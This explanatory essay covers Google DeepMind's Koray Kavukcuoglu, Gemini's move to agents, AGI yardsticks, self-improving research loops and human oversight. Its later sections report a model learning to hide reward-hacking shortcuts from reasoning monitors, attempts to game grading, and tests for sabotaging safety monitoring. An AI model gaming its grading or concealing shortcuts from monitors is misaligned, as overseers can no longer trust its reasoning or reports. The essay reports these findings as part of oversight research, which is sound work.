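An agent acts through tool calls. If someone asks whether a train is late, a model has no way to check by itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names a timetable service and the train. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model continues from there. If no such service exists, a capable model can write its own tool, such as a short program that opens the station's website and picks out the right line. In November 2025, Kavukcuoglu called both using and writing tools a multiplier of intelligence. Tools let a model do things it could not do by thinking alone, and a model that can write them doesn't need a person to supply them.

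He listed two less glamorous priorities first: following instructions and working well in many languages. Following instructions means that the model does what the user asked rather than its own version of the request. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that ignores half a request may delete the wrong files, while a chatbot that does so wastes a minute. He conceded that working well in many languages does not look like the frontier of knowledge, but Google wants users everywhere and can learn more from having more of them.

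Kilpatrick then asked why Google had not paid the same steady attention to agents and tools as to multimodality, where Gemini had been strong since its first version. Kavukcuoglu said nobody had planned it that way. He explained that most of the team were researchers who had been writing papers five years earlier, and that they understood what people needed only once their working environment resembled real use. He also named agents and code as the areas where Gemini 3 had the most room to improve.

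He spoke more frankly about the consequences in September 2026. In the interview that Search Engine Journal quoted, he said Google had to turn Gemini "from a model to an agent", and until then "we were sort of walking around it". Kilpatrick remarked that Gemini 3 had reached the frontier just before the frontier moved to agentic coding. Kavukcuoglu first replied that the lead will always change hands in a competitive field, then accepted the point and said Google had learned how people work with agents while making Gemini 3.5. He now felt "very, very, very comfortable" with the lab's understanding of this.

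His explanation is plausible and fits the timing, since feedback from Antigravity that arrived two or three weeks before a launch came too late to shape most of Gemini 3's training. But distance from users cannot be the full explanation, because Google had more users than almost any other company. It seems to have lacked people who gave Gemini long tasks and watched where it went wrong. Search and a chat app provide little feedback of that kind because most requests there are short.

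Google's releases since then match the priority Kavukcuoglu described. At I/O in May 2026 it launched 3.5 Flash with what The Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* called "all sorts of agent infrastructure". Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital that Antigravity had grown from a programming tool into the shared harness for Search, the Gemini app, Google's cloud business and AI Studio. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Kilpatrick expects harnesses to matter less within about a year, as models learn to do that work themselves. Vinyals similarly predicted that models would assemble their own tools and helper agents for each task. Both predictions go further than Kavukcuoglu's point about models that write their own tools.

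### Deep Think and the main model

Kavukcuoglu used mathematics contests to explain how Google explores new ideas without splitting Gemini into many projects. The lab develops one main model, and researchers test ideas on branches of it. He said that when they prepared for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, they resisted the temptation to build a system that could only solve Olympiad problems. They looked for ideas that would fit the existing models, so that the improvements could return to the main model and reach the public.

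The dates support his claim about speed. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that an advanced Gemini with Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and it put Deep Think in the Gemini app in August. He also said that everyone could use a model from the Olympiad. That somewhat overstates the access, since Google later promised Gemini 3's Deep Think only to subscribers of its Ultra plan.

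It is harder to check whether the ideas flow back into the ordinary models. In September 2026 Kavukcuoglu said that much of the work in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back "like a year or more", on parallel tracks that the lab had now combined. He did not say which tracks, and he declined to talk about new architecture when Kilpatrick invited him to. He thought the basic methods had not changed much. Google still trains a neural network on a large body of data and then improves it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's attempts when they produce good results. But he said the work people gave to models had changed, and models now had to infer what a user wants and handle vague requests.

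He had told Kilpatrick in November 2025 that the greatest risk to Gemini was running out of innovation. He said bigger models and a more polished process would not be enough, and that Google DeepMind and Google Research had to explore more widely outside the Gemini project because it might be too narrow for some ideas. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu said on the company podcast a year later that the lab was moving toward one general approach for science and products. It would move away from separate teams for single projects such as nuclear fusion or AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The two positions are compatible if the general approach leaves room for odd ideas. But AlphaFold came from the kind of separate project the lab is now moving away from, so his 2025 warning also applies to the new approach.

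### Forecasts and release dates

Few of Kavukcuoglu's statements about the future have a deadline. The table sets the ones that do beside some that do not.

| When | What he said | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Image and text generation would start to come together in the near future | No deadline; partly true since Omni |
| November 2025 | In 20 years, AI will not use today's language-model architecture | Open until 2045 |
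| May 2026 | Within a year, Google would be on the way to models that improve parts of Gemini | Open until May 2027 |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 was in its final stage, with release planned for 2026 | Correct |
| November 2026 | Google will be "defining the frontier" | No deadline and no measure |

The September statement is the only one that has clearly come true. DonanımHaber's *Google’ın Türk yapay zeka lideri açıkladı* reported it under a headline that called Gemini 4 almost ready, and Google released the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October. The statement is weak evidence of foresight because he was in charge of the model and was forecasting only a few weeks ahead. But the release does show that the lab could meet a public target again after Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June date.

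By 18 November, Google had followed Argon with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. It released the four models in just over five weeks, a new pace for the company, and each balances speed and depth differently. Faisal describes Neon as a mid-tier model, at $3 per million input tokens.

Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its overall index on 28 October, nine points above Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time. Three weeks later Neon came third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal's report that Gemini had "retaken top spots" in November may be right for other rankings, but Google had already lost first place on this one.

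Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero" and that he was "100 per cent certain" Google would define the frontier. In September he had said that the leading lab would keep changing. If both are true, Google's rank on an index, whether first or third, can't prove him wrong.

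## How does he connect Gemini releases to AGI and human oversight?

After Pichai's opening note, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu began the Gemini 3 announcement by writing, "Today we're taking another big step on the path toward AGI". The term appears only once more in the post, in the name of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. "Another" implies that earlier releases were also steps toward AGI, but Google did not always present them that way.

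| Announcement | Who signed the main text | How it presented the model | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1, December 2023 | Hassabis | Google's "largest and most capable" | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 2.0, December 2024 | Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu | A model "for the agentic era" | Named at the end as what Google is building toward |
| Gemini 2.5, March 2025 | Kavukcuoglu | Google's "most intelligent" | Not mentioned |
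| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu | Google's "most intelligent" | In the first sentence |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | The "next era of frontier intelligence" | Not in the headline or summary |

Google did not define AGI in any of the first four posts. Hassabis co-signed both posts that mention it, and Kavukcuoglu left it out of the 2.5 post, which he signed alone. The term may have been Hassabis's choice, but two posts are not much evidence, and he did not use it in the Gemini 1 post.

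When Gemini 3.5 came out in May 2026, Kavukcuoglu discussed the models' past and future with Kilpatrick, Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals for over 40 minutes. Nobody says "AGI" in The Transcript Desk's version of the conversation. That September, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) introduced the model as one for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". His post for the general release two weeks later, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was subtitled "Built to solve your hardest problems".

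Google DeepMind launched an institute for essays on AGI on 16 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Hassabis, Shane Legg and the Google executive James Manyika introduced it with the words "As we near AGI". Kavukcuoglu is also still committed to the goal. He called reaching AGI first the lab's fixed compass, according to موريس (2026) in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of Stephen Morris's interview for the Financial Times.

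### Google's own yardsticks

Google DeepMind published a definition of AGI in 2023. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of mental tasks they can do, including learning new skills. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. The chatbots of 2023 got the lowest grade, "Emerging".

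The lab used this scale again in April 2025, in a 145-page paper on AGI safety that Axios covered in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). The paper dealt mainly with systems at the 99th-percentile level. In March 2026 the lab's researchers proposed a more detailed method, which divides general intelligence into ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a model with a representative sample of adults on each.

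With either method, Google could say how far a release had moved toward AGI. A model that rises from the 80th to the 95th percentile in mathematics but stays at the 20th in learning an unfamiliar job is better at mathematics but hardly more general. Google described Gemini 3 as a big step toward AGI, but the announcement included no such rating, so readers couldn't tell from it where Google had started or how far it still had to go.

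### Kavukcuoglu's test

In November 2025, Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that Google would build AGI together with the people who use its products, and that usefulness across many kinds of work shows progress. On the company podcast a year later, he said, in Schock's paraphrase, that there will never be an AGI benchmark because no benchmark captures the core of intelligence. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, as they might with a colleague.

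He has a point about benchmarks, because the best models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 and people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues also doubted that a fixed set of tests could cover general intelligence, and wanted a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks.

Morris and colleagues disagreed with Kavukcuoglu, however, about whether use matters. *Levels of AGI* grades what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because laws or habits can keep a capable system from being used. If regulators barred a model from giving legal advice, it could still count as AGI under the paper's definition, but by Kavukcuoglu's test it would not count until people could rely on it.

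It is hard to say what result would show that a Gemini release was not a step toward AGI. A poor benchmark score would not show this, since Kavukcuoglu thinks benchmarks fail to measure what matters. Nor would falling behind a competitor, since he expects the leader to keep changing.

The best reply his statements allow is that a release fails unless people trust it with more of their work than they gave its predecessor. Google could measure this by counting how often users let an agent finish a task without stepping in, and how often they later undo what it did. He judged Gemini by something like this standard in September 2026, when he admitted that Google had been "walking around" the job of turning its model into an agent.

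This is a real test, but trust can grow faster than reliability. When Gemini 3 Pro lacked the right answer to a hard factual question, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, and a user who could not tell the answer was wrong might have trusted it more. The test would therefore need an error rate as well as a count of delegated decisions. Google has the data for both, but Kavukcuoglu would not give the Financial Times even user numbers.

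Kavukcuoglu's warning that Gemini's greatest risk is running out of innovation also suggests that a model that improves only because Google spent more on computing is a smaller step than its scores imply. According to Schock, he told the company podcast that each Gemini generation is a hand-built, one-off piece of work. Google does not publish how much of each generation's gain comes from new ideas and how much from extra computing. Kavukcuoglu did say that Gemini's models still lack an exact understanding of physics, even though they can make flowing water or a collision look right.

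### Self-improvement, from forecast to claim

The innovation he wants may increasingly come from the models. In May 2026 Kilpatrick asked for predictions for the following year, and Kavukcuoglu answered "self-learning". Models already wrote good code, and the lab used them in its research. He expected researchers to rely on them more and eventually, "at least at the experimental level", to let them improve components of Gemini. In The Transcript Desk's version, he said that by the next year Google would "definitely be on that path and likely talking about the results". Dean made a bolder prediction, that models and agents would generate significant components with researchers guiding them.

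Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after training ends, is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) called both recursive self-improvement when it reported Hassabis's remark that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild". Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that self-learning and continual learning were related, and for some people the same, but his examples were about building the next model.

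羅 describes the loop he had in mind by November, in which AI helps write code, design experiments and analyse results, and the improved model then joins the next round of research.

1. Researchers choose a goal, such as fewer mistakes in long programming tasks, and give agents some computing power.
2. An agent proposes a change to the training data or method and writes the code for it.
3. It trains a small model with the change and compares it with one trained without.
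4. Researchers look at the most promising results and decide which to include in the next big training run.
5. The new Gemini replaces the old one as the agent, and the round begins again.

At Google, agents now do part of this with little help. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reported from the company podcast that agents choose experiments, manage the computing budget and run the experiments. People still decide how much computing power the agents get, and Kavukcuoglu's job includes settling disputes between teams over Google's scarce AI chips. Schock cites a report by The Information that agents also help train the models under human supervision.

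On 29 November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement was behind the recent leap in the lab's abilities and its faster releases. The May forecast has six months left, but its modest terms already seem to have been met, because Google is on that path and its chief is talking about the results.

It is less clear how large those results are. In the same interview, he also gave another explanation for the lab's progress. According to موريس's text, he said that no big change had made the lab good overnight. Six or seven months earlier, he said, it had worked out which investments it needed and made the right bets, which then paid off one by one. The lab would have made those bets in April or May, when he was still describing models that improve Gemini as a future development. Self-improvement may well have made the bets pay off sooner, but people seem to have chosen them.

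Google's own safety assessment is the strongest reason for caution. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and adds that some components are "getting automated, but humans remain involved". According to The News International's account of the report, the share of Google's code changes in which AI did about 75% or more of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

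AI can write nearly all the code without making the whole project much faster. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI does it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 3% of the original time and the other 70% is unchanged, so the project still takes 73% as long as before. To go much faster, the lab would also have to speed up the experiments, the decisions and the final training run.

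So the October finding and the November claim can both be true if the acceleration was real but modest, or if it grew with the later Gemini 4 models. Google also had opposite incentives in making the two statements. Machine learning research is one of the areas of severe risk in its Frontier Safety Framework, as Google DeepMind noted in its report on Gemini 3, so a finding of strong acceleration could oblige the company to add safeguards. But investors want to hear about acceleration. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after they balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI this year. In The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, the lab's chief strategy officer, called such spending across the industry a bet on recursive self-improvement and conceded that today's revenue cannot justify it.

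Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for how much time the agents saved, how many of their ideas ended up in Gemini 4 or how much of the lab's computing power they control. Without them, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the recent leap came from self-improvement.

### The promise of human oversight

In the interview in which he credited self-improvement, Kavukcuoglu also promised that Google would not *completely* give up human supervision. He said people could lose control of a system more capable than they are. Both موريس and 羅 include the qualifier, which matters because Google could reduce supervision a great deal and still keep the promise.

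This promise is also in tension with his test for AGI. If AGI arrives when people leave decisions to AI, then progress toward it partly means people deciding less. His comparison with a colleague suggests how both could hold, since a manager can delegate a decision and still check it, reverse it or take the job back. But checking takes time, and agents that run experiments day and night will produce more than anyone can read.

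Much of the current supervision happens because the models need it. An engineer who has to correct an agent repeatedly also sees what it is doing. If the 88% figure falls, Google will have to deliberately arrange the oversight it now gets as a side effect.

DeepMind's main plan for oversight is to read the models' reasoning. Before an agent acts, it writes out its thinking in ordinary language, and a person or another program can check it for bad intentions. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu said on the company podcast that the lab deliberately does not reward this text in training. The worry is that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good will learn to write it regardless of what it then does. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made the same case in a DeepMind Institute essay, which calls the written reasoning a window that developers must try to keep open.

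Google has an example of training that made a model's written reasoning less useful for oversight. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get credit without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, and anyone who counted only those would have thought that the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

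The accident supports Kavukcuoglu's policy of leaving the reasoning alone, but it is less reassuring about his promise, because a mistake in the training setup weakened oversight even though nobody at Google had chosen to weaken it. Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that gave it an incentive to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

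Kavukcuoglu has said that safety belongs in every stage of development, and the Argon report is organised roughly by stage. Google describes measures during training, safeguards that run while the model answers, and monitoring of accounts after launch. A section on "AI control" covers ways to monitor the model and prevent harmful actions.

The company did not always show this work in time. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that Google had made at an international summit in 2024. According to Fortune (2025), they complained that the lab had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Kavukcuoglu had announced alone that March, without key safety information. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter and also published a timeline of the dispute. In April, a Google spokesperson had told Fortune that the company tested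 the model internally before release. Google published the model card on 16 April and added a mention of outside testers on 28 April, but did not name them.

The lawmakers complained about what Google had told the public, but the reply addresses a different charge, that Google released the model untested. Google has since been quicker to inform the public. Dragan and Popa's post on Argon appeared on 13 October 2026, the day the model became generally available, and that month's safety report is 217 pages long.
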